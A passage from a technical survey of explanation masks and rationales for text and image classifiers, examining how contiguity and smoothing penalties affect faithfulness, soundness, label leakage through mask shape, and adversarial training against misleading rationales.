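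Suppose the earlier sentence "I would not, despite the handsome bottle, call this beer pleasant" appears in the middle of a review, and the model handles the negation correctly and ignores the seven words between "not" and "pleasant". Using invented numbers, the loss for the label "negative" is 0.10 if the mask keeps both words, 0.25 if it keeps only "not", 2.5 if it keeps only "pleasant", and 0.69 if it keeps neither. The table shows the totals after adding the two penalties to these losses, and the best mask in each column has the lowest total.

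| Words kept | λ₁ = 0.01, λ₂ = 0 | λ₁ = 0.01, λ₂ = 0.1 | λ₁ = 0.05, λ₂ = 0 | λ₁ = 0.05, λ₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "pleasant" | **0.12** | 0.52 | **0.20** | 0.60 |
| Everything from "not" to "pleasant" | 0.19 | **0.39** | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| "not" alone | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.30 | **0.50** |
| "pleasant" alone | 2.51 | 2.71 | 2.55 | 2.75 |
| Neither | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Without the contiguity penalty, the mask shows the right two words at both values of λ₁. With the penalty, it shows seven words the model ignores when λ₁ is low and omits "pleasant" when λ₁ is high.

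The long span wrongly suggests that "handsome" affected the prediction, but showing only "not" is worse. A crude model that classifies every review containing "not" as negative would get the same rationale, so the reader couldn't distinguish it from a model that interprets the sentence correctly. Without the penalty, the two models would get different masks.

Filler does less harm, because the reader is still looking at the right phrase. In "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", suppose the model uses only "pleasant" and "color", and both are valuable enough to keep. With Lei and colleagues' ratio, the penalty adds the words between them, and the rationale becomes "pleasant ruby red-amber color". A reader may conclude that the model predicts higher ratings for ruby beers, although replacing "ruby red-amber" with "pale straw" would not change the prediction.

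It is also hard to establish that a model ignored a word. Brinner and Zarrieß argue that a rationale should include context because "good" has a different effect after "not". They add that the context matters even when there is no "not", since the model needs it to confirm that the word is absent. In the beer phrase, deleting "very" might change nothing, while replacing it with "barely" lowers the predicted rating. Whether the model ignored "very" would then depend on whether the test deletes the word or replaces it.

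This is a good reason to show the words that could modify "pleasant", but the fused lasso doesn't use grammar, so it doesn't select those words in particular.

### What a select-then-predict model guarantees

The penalty is easier to defend in a select-then-predict model, because the predictor receives only the selected words. If the penalty makes the selector drop "pleasant", the predictor makes its prediction without that word. The prediction may be worse, but at any penalty strength the rationale contains every word the predictor could have used.

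However, the bound becomes less informative as the rationale grows, because a rationale that contains the whole text also satisfies it. When the penalty extends a rationale from two words to nine, the reader learns less about which words mattered.

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested whether words the model doesn't use end up in such rationales. They took 12,000 reviews from BeerAdvocate, gave them random labels, and edited the articles ("a", "an" and "the") so that only these words predicted the label. In a harder version, they split each review in two. The articles in one half depended on the label, while those in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random regardless of the label.

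Zhou and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' model and HardKuma on these reviews, and accuracy was above 97% in every case. In the harder version, both models selected almost only articles, but Lei and colleagues' model in particular missed some informative articles and selected uninformative ones. A reader would see the same highlighting on a "the" that decided the label and a "the" that the predictor ignored.

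These rationales included unused words even without a contiguity penalty, which Zhou and colleagues had removed because the planted evidence was scattered. A strong penalty would probably have added many more. Articles made up 7.9% of the words, or about 11 in a 145-word review. A 13-word rationale could include all 11 if its words were chosen freely, but a contiguous block of 13 words contains only one on average. In the simpler version of the test, one article is enough to reveal the label, so accuracy could stay high even if the other 12 words were filler.

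The bound also doesn't explain why the selector chose these words. In the earlier review, for example, the selector passed on "disappointed" because of "Iran". With a contiguity penalty, the selector may also choose a word only because it lies between two others.

### Smoothing the explanation of a fixed model

A post-hoc mask has no such guarantee, because the fixed model makes the same predictions whichever mask is shown with them. Long, contiguous spans are therefore not evidence that the model processes text in phrases, since the penalty alone could have produced them.

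Ju and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of contiguity on such explanations. Their method starts with each word as its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that interact most, meaning that the importance of one depends most on the presence of the other. One version could merge any two groups, while the other could merge only neighbours, so every group was a span. They used both to explain the same BERT classifiers, one for SST-2 (a version of SST with two labels) and one for MNLI.

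They then replaced the most important words with padding and measured how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell further with the unrestricted version on both datasets, at every percentage of words replaced. The span-only version still did clearly better than scoring words one at a time. Grouping words helped, but requiring the groups to be contiguous lost part of the benefit. Such a requirement is again stricter than a penalty.

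A smooth image mask can include irrelevant detail, much as a contiguous text rationale can include filler words. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) points out that such a mask has limited ability to separate a fine pattern that affects the classifier's output from a nearby one that doesn't. Its method, ShearletX, drops the smoothness penalty and builds the explanation from a small number of edges, textures and smooth patches.

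Strong smoothing can also move the highlight away from the evidence. In *Ablation Path Saliency*, Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) gradually replace a photograph with a neutral image, such as a blurred copy, and search for the order of replacement that keeps the classifier confident for longest. They smooth the masks with a Gaussian filter after each step of the search. In a photograph of a dog, strong smoothing shrank the highlight to a single patch in a corner. The patch covered enough of the dog's head to preserve the classification, but its peak was in front of the nose.

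They think the search tends to select corners because three quarters of the slope around a peak in a corner falls outside the image. Total variation has the same bias if it leaves out the image border, since it then counts only half the perimeter of a square in a corner.

The problem also appeared in the pointing game, a benchmark that counts how often the peak of the highlight falls on the labelled object. In a 100-image test, one version of the method with a 7-pixel filter scored 52.4% on photographs from the VOC dataset, while always pointing at the centre scored 71.4%. When Sagemüller and Verdier suppressed the borders of the finished masks, the score rose to 76.4%. The pointing game doesn't measure faithfulness, since a classifier may rely on the background. But suppressing the borders didn't change the classifier, so the smoothing probably caused the low score.

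Too little smoothing was also harmful. With a narrow filter, many masks acted as adversarial inputs and kept the classifier implausibly confident. In the version Sagemüller and Verdier recommend, these masks disappeared once the filter reached 5 pixels, and the pointing score peaked at 7. Because the right strength can't be known in advance, Sagemüller and Verdier suggest using the disappearance of these masks as a guide.

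Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, estimate each pixel's importance by adding random noise to the image and recording how the prediction changes. For large images, they blur the noise so that neighbouring pixels change together, which makes it more likely that a whole local pattern disappears. But blurring breaks the estimate's assumption that the noise in each pixel is independent. They therefore describe a trade-off between usefulness and correctness, and recommend blurring the noise only for inputs with very many values.

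Smoothing the noise can make an explanation less correct. Suppose that a model's output equals the value of pixel A and doesn't depend on its neighbour B, and that the noise in the two pixels has a correlation of 0.5. A method that treats the noise in the two pixels as independent will give A an importance of 1 and B an importance of 0.5 instead of 0, because B tends to rise when A does. Cai and Wunder used smoothed noise for all their main results on large photographs, so those results don't show how much the smoothing reduced correctness.

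### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness of spans

*Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) compared contiguous and top-k rationales for fixed classifiers on four datasets, using six methods for scoring the importance of words. The paper's own approach can choose a scoring method, a length and a type (contiguous or top-k) separately for each text. It masks each candidate rationale and keeps the one whose removal changes the model's output most.

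The table gives sufficiency first and comprehensiveness second. Chrysostomou and Aletras rescale both so that higher is better.

| Type | Chosen for each text | SST | MultiRC | AGNews | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | Nothing | 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.12 / 0.42 | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.43 / 0.80 |
| Contiguous | Nothing | 0.71 / 0.46 | 0.07 / 0.47 | 0.41 / 0.17 | 0.85 / 0.55 |
| Top-k | Scoring method | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.09 / 0.59 | 0.44 / 0.41 | 0.38 / 0.84 |
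| Contiguous | Scoring method | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.07 / 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.22 | 0.82 / 0.59 |
| Top-k | Scoring method and length | 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.62 | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.36 / 0.86 |
| Either | Scoring method, length and type | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.06 / 0.69 | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.49 / 0.88 |

The two rows that vary only the scoring method between texts isolate contiguity better than the two in which nothing varies, because each of the latter uses the scoring method that worked best for its own type of rationale. In the better pair, the rationales are the same length and the same rule picks from the same six methods, although it may pick different ones for contiguous and top-k rationales. Contiguous rationales were less comprehensive by 0.11 on SST, 0.19 on AGNews and 0.25 on Evidence Inference, and about equal on MultiRC. Their sufficiency was within 0.04 of top-k on three datasets and 0.44 higher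 on Evidence Inference.

Choosing the scoring method, length and type (top-k or contiguous) separately for each text gave the highest comprehensiveness on every dataset, with ties on SST and AGNews. Compared with top-k rationales whose scoring method and length were already chosen this way, choosing the type added 0.07 on MultiRC and 0.02 on the others. Some gain was to be expected, because the selection is based on the largest change after removal, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures, and allowing both types adds candidates. Sufficiency isn't part of the selection rule. On Evidence Inference, it was only 0.49 when all three were chosen for each text, compared with 0.85 for contiguous rationales of fixed length.

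Flexible length helped contiguous rationales more than top-k ones. On Evidence Inference, it multiplied comprehensiveness by 1.1 to 1.5 for contiguous rationales and by 1.0 to 1.2 for top-k rationales, depending on the scoring method, even though the average length fell from 10% to 7% of the text. Chrysostomou and Aletras conclude that overly long rationales contain unnecessary information. But trying several lengths also means trying several places for a contiguous rationale, because the best block of 25 words can be in a different place from the best block of 36, whereas a shorter top-k selection is always part of the longer one.

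Neither score measures filler directly. If a word has no effect on the model's predictions, adding it to a rationale changes neither the prediction from the rationale alone nor the prediction from the text with the rationale removed. Filler lowers the scores only when the rationale's length is fixed and the filler takes the place of useful words.

An example from Chrysostomou and Aletras shows how misleading this can be. A classifier read a trial abstract and wrongly answered that a treatment had significantly increased a score at 12 months. The fixed-length rationale included the statement that there was no difference at 12 months, which contradicts the answer. A shorter rationale ended before that statement, yet both rationales got perfect scores on both measures.

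Brinner and Zarrieß tested their masks on the Movies dataset with a BERT classifier. They ranked the words in each review by mask value, kept or removed the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%, and averaged the results. Here lower sufficiency is better. The last column shows the span-based overlap with human highlights.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | −0.015 | 0.728 | 0.079 |
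| Occlusion | 0.022 | 0.415 | 0.125 |
| Brinner and Zarrieß's masks | 0.028 | 0.518 | 0.163 |
| The same without the reward for width | 0.036 | 0.535 | 0.091 |
| LIME | 0.047 | 0.496 | 0.076 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.048 | 0.528 | 0.071 |

Only Shapley value sampling beat the masks on both faithfulness measures. It adds words in random orders and records how the output changes, and Brinner and Zarrieß attribute its lead to how closely this resembles the tests. Their own method has a similar advantage, because it optimises nearly the same two quantities with the same padding.

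The comparison between methods doesn't isolate the effect of contiguity, because the methods have different objectives. Brinner and Zarrieß also set occlusion and LIME to hide several neighbouring tokens at once, which smooths those methods' scores too.

Removing the reward for width isolates an increase in smoothing. With the reward, sufficiency improved by 0.008 and comprehensiveness worsened by 0.017, while overlap with human spans rose from 0.091 to 0.163. If those small differences are reliable, the extra smoothing reduced faithfulness only slightly and brought the masks much closer to human highlights. But the version without the reward still has some smoothing, because each word starts with a width of 2, at which 61% of its influence reaches the next word, and the search can keep or increase that width.

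The image results show the same pattern. On 500 photographs classified by ResNet-101, a standard classifier, Brinner and Zarrieß's masks had better sufficiency than integrated gradients (0.196 against 0.344) but worse comprehensiveness (0.612 against 0.641). They explain that integrated gradients often picks single pixels all over the image, and that removing them quickly weakens a prediction.

*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) reports that a mask with a total variation penalty did very well on insertion, a test that reveals the highlighted pixels first and so resembles sufficiency. On deletion, which resembles comprehensiveness, most methods did no better than a random mask, so the test was of little use for judging any of them.

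### Unnatural inputs

All these scores come from inputs with parts missing, and Chang and colleagues object that a classifier's behaviour on such inputs is ill-defined. The shape of the rationale determines how badly the test breaks up the text.

For example, if a 60-word rationale from a 300-word passage is one block, the sufficiency test gives the model continuous text, and the comprehensiveness test gives it the passage with one gap. If the 60 words are scattered at random, they form about 48 pieces, so the sufficiency test gives the model those separate fragments, and the comprehensiveness test gives it the passage with about 48 gaps.

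If strange text makes the model less confident, sufficiency will be biased towards spans and comprehensiveness towards scattered words. Many of the results above fit this pattern, including the large differences on Evidence Inference and both of Brinner and Zarrieß's comparisons. But texts that really do repeat their evidence would produce much the same pattern, since one block can contain enough evidence while other copies remain outside it.

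For Evidence Inference, we can judge how much of the difference is due to strangeness by comparing classifiers trained on the selected text with a fixed one. When Jain and colleagues trained new classifiers on the selected text, contiguous rationales did better than top-k ones by only 0.02 or 0.05 in F1. With Chrysostomou and Aletras's fixed classifier, the difference in sufficiency was 0.42 or 0.44. The measures and models differ, but the scattered words seem to have contained much more information than the fixed classifier could use.

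On MultiRC, contiguous rationales were less sufficient and more comprehensive than top-k ones, but the differences were small. The bias from unnatural inputs would produce the opposite pattern, so it is unlikely to explain them.

Results also depend on how researchers remove words. Ju and colleagues tried both replacing words with padding and deleting them. Their unrestricted groups beat HEDGE, a method limited to spans, in both cases, but by less with deletion. With the top 20% of words on SST-2, the lead was 13.9 points with padding and 9.6 with deletion. On MNLI, it was 5.4 and 3.9. The comparison with LIME, which scores single words, was less stable. On MNLI, the unrestricted groups led by 5.2 points with padding but trailed by 0.5 with deletion.

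Large language models can interpret an explicit marker in place of a missing word. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) asks a model to list the words that matter most for a paragraph's sentiment, replaces them with a redaction notice, and then asks for the sentiment. If the list was faithful, the model shouldn't be able to determine the sentiment. The test assumes that the model interprets the notice correctly.

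Chang and colleagues' remedy is to fill the missing region with realistic content, which could favour contiguous masks on comprehensiveness. The context of a single missing word often reveals roughly what it was, so the filler may restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove. This is less likely when a whole passage is missing, because the remaining text gives fewer clues to what it said.

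Retraining the classifier on altered texts trains it to handle the gaps, but the test then measures a different model. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that relies on one feature and a retrained model that does equally well with another. Anyone relying on the test would wrongly conclude that the first feature hadn't mattered to the original model.

It may be simpler to compare each rationale's scores with those of equally fragmented random words, the baseline Shen and colleagues used for human readers.

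Smoothing can also create unnatural inputs, because a soft mask with gradual edges leaves more of the input partly kept. Sagemüller and Verdier compare this to blending a person halfway into a picture of a hallway, where the result looks more like a ghost than half a person. Their method therefore pushes mask values towards 0 and 1 during the search.

### Planted evidence

Researchers can avoid deletion tests by planting evidence and checking whether an explanation includes it. But as with Ruggeri and Signorelli's random strings, a model may not use everything they plant. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network that reached 100% accuracy on artificial images by using the planted objects near the edge and ignoring those in the centre. A mask that left out the central objects would look incomplete but would describe that network correctly.

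Zhou and colleagues also planted evidence in photographs of birds, for example a watermark that revealed a randomly assigned label. None of the five explanation methods they tested reliably placed nearly all the importance on the altered region. One of the five, SmoothGrad, averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. Zhou and colleagues note that its maps are less noisy and easier to read than plain gradient maps, but that it isn't clear whether such maps should be smooth.

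Time series, such as a patient's readings over several days, suit this kind of test because neighbouring time steps are related much as neighbouring words are. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) compares masks against the inputs known to be important. It calculates precision and recall at every cut-off from 0 to 1 and averages each across the cut-offs.

*CGS-Mask* (2023) uses these measures to test masks made of strips, each covering several consecutive time steps. On synthetic data, the strips found more of the truly important inputs than other methods did. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness, because the method also uses binary mask values and a different search procedure.

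The hard values alone could raise the recall score. Suppose a soft mask gives every important input a value of 0.6 and everything else 0. It separates the inputs perfectly, but no input passes a cut-off above 0.6, so its recall averaged over all cut-offs is 0.6. A hard mask that selects the same inputs scores 1.

*TimeREISE* (2022) measures smoothness by adding up the absolute differences between neighbouring importance scores, the same sum as in the fused lasso. Its explanations scored 0.0267, compared with 0.0565 for the next smoothest method, because it creates its masks at low resolution and enlarges them. The paper treats lower values as easier on the reader, but warns that they might conflict with the exact correctness of the scores. Measuring that conflict would require varying only the smoothness of a mask and comparing the results with evidence that the model is known to use.

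## Whether smoothing stops masks from justifying wrong answers

Smoothing can also make an explanation more trustworthy. Suppose a search finds a small part of a photograph from which a network still recognises a ship. This is only weak evidence that the network relied on that part if the same search can also find a mask that makes the network output "cat". A contiguity penalty may help by leaving the search fewer masks to choose from.

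An unconstrained mask can support a wrong label in two ways. It can keep whatever evidence favours that label and hide the rest. It can also use the positions of the removed pixels, since a grey patch beside a patch of sky creates an edge that was not in the photograph. Researchers first used a total variation penalty to suppress such artefacts. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi, Yu and colleagues measured how well the penalty keeps masks from supporting wrong labels.

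### Completeness and soundness

Gupta and colleagues borrow the terms "complete" and "sound" from logic, where a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it cannot prove a false one. Here, the mask serves as a proof that the network gives an image the label a. A method is complete if it can justify the labels the network gives, and sound if it cannot justify any others.

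Truth is a matter of degree in this setting. Write f(a) for the probability that the network gives label a on the full image. To score a mask made for that label, Gupta and colleagues keep the highest-ranked pixel, then the top two, and so on up to the whole image, filling the rest with grey each time. The average probability of label a over all these steps is g(a). Then

completeness = g(a) / f(a), or 1 if that is smaller

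soundness = f(a) / g(a), or 1 if that is smaller

Completeness is low if the mask makes a label look less likely than the network's own probability for it, and soundness is low if the mask makes the label look more likely. The full definitions also set a minimum for very small probabilities, so that labels with almost no probability under the network do not dominate the scores. Each image receives its worst score over all labels, so a method has to produce a mask for every label, not only the predicted one.

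In one example, the network gives a photograph a 67% probability of "desk" and a 13% probability of "desktop computer". The table compares masks from Gupta and colleagues' own method, at two total variation weights, with a mask from Phang and colleagues:

| Mask | g(desk) | g(desktop computer) | Worst completeness | Worst soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
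| Weight 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.43 | about 0.08 | 0.58 | 1 |

With the weaker penalty, the search finds a mask that raises the apparent probability of "desktop computer" from 0.13 to 0.29, which gives a soundness of about 0.44. With a penalty ten times as strong, the best mask it finds raises that probability to only 0.15, and the mask for "desk" loses very little.

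Phang and colleagues' masks have perfect soundness because the network that makes them never receives a label, so it returns the same mask for "desk" and "desktop computer". When Gupta and colleagues changed their own method to use the correct label's mask for every other label too, its soundness rose sharply, with no loss of completeness. A high soundness score is therefore informative only if the method searched for masks that justify the wrong labels.

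*Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an explanation for the predicted class can also make that class look more probable than it is, by leaving out features that count against it.

### Results on photographs

Gupta and colleagues ran their main test on 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. They also computed three older scores: the insertion and deletion tests from the previous section, and the saliency metric, which combines the size of a box around the highlighted region with the classifier's confidence in what the box contains. Higher scores are better for insertion, and lower scores are better for the other two.

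| Mask | Completeness | Soundness | Insertion | Deletion | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.001, coarse mask | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | −1.01 |
| Weight 0.01, coarse mask | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.50 | −0.90 |
| Weight 0.01, full-resolution mask | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.49 | −1.18 |
| Random mask | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.35 |

Raising the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.01 increased soundness by 0.19 and lowered completeness by only 0.03. All three older scores got worse, so a researcher who used them to tune the penalty would have chosen the smaller weight. Those scores are computed from only one label per image, so they can't show that wrong labels became harder to support.

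The coarse mask improved soundness even more than the penalty did. Gupta and colleagues normally optimise a small mask and enlarge it fourfold in height and width. When they optimised every pixel separately at the same penalty weight, soundness fell from 0.84 to 0.58. A random mask scored 0.69, higher than the weakly smoothed one, because a mask that highlights nothing in particular doesn't support wrong labels. Soundness is therefore informative only alongside completeness.

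On three other datasets they considered only the network's two most probable labels, again with grey filling. Each cell gives completeness first and soundness second:

| Dataset | No penalty | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 0.92 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.39 | 0.77 / 0.57 |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 0.80 / 0.28 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.55 / 0.75 |
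| ImageNet, full-resolution masks | 0.97 / 0.19 | 0.76 / 0.70 | not reported |

Soundness rose in every case, but completeness fell more than it did on Imagenette. Gupta and colleagues call the decrease slight, which is hard to accept for ImageNet, where completeness dropped by 0.21.

Smoothing also gave much less protection when the search could try every wrong label. A separate CIFAR-10 test used the worst result across all ten labels and counted any probability below 0.1 as 0.1, so soundness could not fall below 0.10. Average soundness was 0.10 without a penalty, 0.11 at a weight of 0.01 and 0.19 at a weight of 0.1. Without a penalty or at a weight of 0.01, the search could therefore make the network almost certain of some wrong label on nearly every image. Even with the strongest penalty, average soundness corresponded to a probability of about one half for a wrong label.

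One smoothed mask makes a network favor "frog" for a photograph of a bird. On the full photograph, the network gives "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" at most 0.00001. With the mask made for "frog", the average probability of "frog" rises to 0.71. A mask made for "cat" on a photograph of a ship was less successful, at 0.18.

### Why allowing fewer masks helps

Gupta and colleagues also prove a theorem about linear classifiers. Such a classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight to get that feature's contribution, then outputs "positive" or "negative" according to the sign of the contributions' sum. If the sum is positive but some contributions are negative, a free mask can justify "negative" by keeping only the negative ones.

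The theorem restricts the mask to one unbroken run of features, after shuffling the features into a random order. If the run is long enough, then with high probability the method can find a run that supports the classifier's actual answer, and no run of that length supports the opposite answer. The required length is proportional to

log(d/δ) / γ²

where d is the number of features, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and γ is the margin, meaning the least by which the total can differ from zero. The theorem assumes that the contributions are spread out, so that no few features decide the answer.

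The proof starts from the fact that, after the shuffle, any particular run is a random sample of the contributions. The average of all the contributions has the same sign as the classifier's answer, so the chance that a sample's total has the wrong sign shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer. The next step is to add up this chance over all possible runs. There are fewer than d of them, so the sum is small once the runs are moderately long. The argument fails for free masks because their number grows exponentially with their length.

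For example, suppose that a text has 20 words, of which 16 contribute +1 and four contribute −1. The total is 12, so the answer is "positive". A mask of six words supports "negative" only if it contains all four negative words. The table shows how many masks do so, averaged over all orders of the words:

| Masks allowed | Number of masks | Average number that support "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Any six words | 38,760 | 120 |
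| Six words in exactly two spans | 525 | 1.6 |
| Six words in one span | 15 | 0.05 |

A free search always finds a mask that justifies the wrong answer. When limited to one span, it finds one in only about 3% of the possible orders, while any particular span supports the right answer 94% of the time. With exactly two spans, it finds one in about 39% of the orders. The protection also depends on the margin. With 12 positive and eight negative words, about two single spans support "negative" on average.

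The theorem applies to shuffled features, so its benefit cannot come from masks that look natural. In the original order, the features in the chosen run would be scattered across the input. Any other list of 15 six-word masks, if fixed without looking at the contributions, would give the same average of 0.05, however scattered the masks were.

This protection can be weaker in real texts, because their words are not in random order. If the four negative words are neighbours in a complaint that a beer is "sour, thin, flat and stale", a six-word span can always cover them. The theorem suggests why smoothing helps against coincidental evidence scattered over an input, but it doesn't guarantee protection when evidence for the wrong label forms a phrase.

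### What the shape of a mask can give away

The number of allowed masks also limits how much information a mask's shape can carry. Choosing among 38,760 masks can convey about 15 bits, among 525 about nine, and among 15 about four. These figures are illustrative and unpublished, but several papers study this kind of leak.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a task in which a classifier must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation covers the object. If a test removes the highlighted pixels and trains a new classifier on what remains, that classifier can still answer correctly from the position of the hole. The explanation will then be scored as if it had missed the evidence.

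A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without any pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full images. These masks came from a variant of SmoothGrad, which tends to give less noisy maps. So cleaner-looking masks can still reveal the class, perhaps because they trace the outline of the object. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) supplements the usual insertion and deletion scores with a test designed to reduce this leak.

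When a selector and a predictor train together, the selector can learn to leak the answer by encoding it in which inputs it keeps. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained such a pair on handwritten digits and let the selector keep only one pixel of each image. The predictor still identified 96% of the digits. A single pixel's value contains almost no information about the digit, so the selector must have recognised the digit and passed on the answer through the pixel's position.

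Even a small set of contiguous masks can encode the label. Jethani and colleagues prove that selecting one feature is enough to do so if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, and a mask of one pixel is as contiguous as a mask can be. The 15 spans in the twenty-word example could likewise encode up to 15 classes, and a sentiment classifier needs only two. A selector could use spans in the first half of the text for "positive" and spans in the second half for "negative". Restricting the mask to one span does rule out finer codes. Jethani and colleagues point out that a selector can use different masks to convey different degrees of certainty, but with 15 masks, the choice of mask alone can convey at most 15 degrees.

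Allowing fewer masks therefore helps in different ways in the two settings. A post-hoc search has to find a mask that happens to mislead a fixed network, so each mask removed leaves one fewer chance of finding one. Two networks trained together can learn a shared meaning for whichever masks remain.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* describes a standard model trained with the fused-lasso term, yet for one beer review labelled positive for appearance, the model selected only a full stop and still predicted "positive". The paper also reports a test in which a selector was trained only on the length and contiguity penalties. It had no incentive to find evidence, so it picked an arbitrary 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews but did much worse on new ones, because it had learned accidental patterns. A predictor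 trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same selections, so they contained little evidence about the beer.

### Codes made of sensible words

A rationale can leak the label even when every selected word looks relevant. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, compare a prediction based only on the values of the selected inputs with one that also uses the fact that the method selected them. By their definition, the explanation encodes information about the label if the two predictions differ. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines label leakage in much the same way.

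Puli and colleagues tested this on the language model Llama 3 with artificial reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow". Some reviews ended with "that is it" and others with "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and all the words it had used to determine it. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the ending, even though the ending determined which adjective applied. A reader who sees only "resplendent" learns that the film was good, but not that the model needed the last sentence to get this answer.

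A contiguity penalty might make such omissions more common. A full rationale for the reversed review must include both "resplendent" and the final instruction, which are several words apart. Adding the second span increases the penalty, although "resplendent" alone already lets a predictor give the right answer. Jethani and colleagues prove that even a penalty on each selected input is enough to make jointly trained models leave out features that only determine which other features matter. *Hide&amp;Seek* (2026) finds that two well-known methods of this kind can leak information under broader conditions than earlier work had assumed, with no limit on the number of classes.

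The leak is also difficult to detect. Jethani and colleagues proposed checking rationales with a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs, so that it cannot learn a selector's code. But Hsia and colleagues built ten-word explanations of film reviews purely to signal the predicted label, and this evaluator still reached 83.7% accuracy from them. They had chosen words typical of each label, which are convincing evidence for that label even without knowledge of the code.

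Other remedies hide the shape of the mask instead of simplifying it. Rong and colleagues fill each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removed area harder to detect. They ranked explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a constant filler and 0.61 with the new one.

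In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) use varied samples during training to fill the parts of the input that the mask hides. They tested this on pictures of a handwritten digit beside an item of clothing, where only the digit determined the label, so selecting any of the clothing was an error. When around 10% of the pixels were selected, their model selected less of the clothing than models with a constant filler. They leave penalties that favour connected masks to future work, and propose them only to make the masks easier to read.

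### Training against misleading rationales

A more direct way to get soundness is to train the predictor against a selector that is trained to mislead it. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) does this with three networks. Merlin selects part of an image to lead the classifier, Arthur, to the right class, and Morgana selects a part to lead Arthur to the wrong one. Arthur's input doesn't identify which network made the selection, and Arthur can answer "Don't know".

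Suppose photographs of boats and islands both contain sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin could send sea for every boat and sky for every island, and Arthur would learn the code. Morgana can exploit the code by sending sky from a photograph of a boat to make Arthur answer "island". Arthur then has to stop trusting both features, and Merlin has to send something that appears in only one class.

In this framework, completeness is the probability that Arthur is right with Merlin's selections, and soundness is the probability that Morgana doesn't lead him to the wrong class. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that when both are high, Merlin's selections must carry information about the class, unless the dataset has a particular kind of imbalance. In their example, one class contains six pictures with a single fruit each, and the other contains one picture with all six fruits. Each fruit appears once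 in each class, so it carries no information about the class by itself. Arthur can still treat any fruit as a sign of the first class, because Morgana can use this to mislead him only in the picture with all six. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on this framework, also warns that a large imbalance allows uninformative selections even when completeness and soundness are high.

The number of allowed masks also matters. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that their measure of the imbalance cannot exceed the number of different masks possible for one input, and they note that one could allow only connected masks. In the twenty-word example, this upper bound would be 38,760 for masks of any six words and 15 for masks of six consecutive words. The true imbalance may be far below either bound, so restricting the masks allows a stronger guarantee but may not change how the model behaves.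 Wäldchen and colleagues' guarantees cover two classes, and their experiments use small image datasets.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* applies a similar idea to text. A third network looks for a rationale that makes the predictor give the wrong label, and the predictor then learns to treat that rationale as uninformative. The objective always includes the contiguity penalty, so the method does not show whether the penalty makes such misleading rationales harder to find. No published study seems to have compared the soundness of text masks with and without a contiguity penalty.

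Such a comparison would need care because many texts contain real evidence for more than one label. A favourable beer review may include the sentence "the smell is horrible", which alone would lead most classifiers to answer "negative". Smoothing cannot prevent a mask from selecting that sentence, since it is a single span. Gupta and colleagues found the same issue in photographs containing both elephants and zebras, where the network was confident of only one animal. Their method produced a sensible mask for each animal. They count this as an advantage, although a mask that makes "zebra" look likely lowers the soundness score. They leave open how to define soundness for images with several correct labels.

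Neither completeness nor soundness involves a human reader. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend them as a sanity check alongside other tests, and warn against using them as proof that an explanation method is safe for high-risk decisions.
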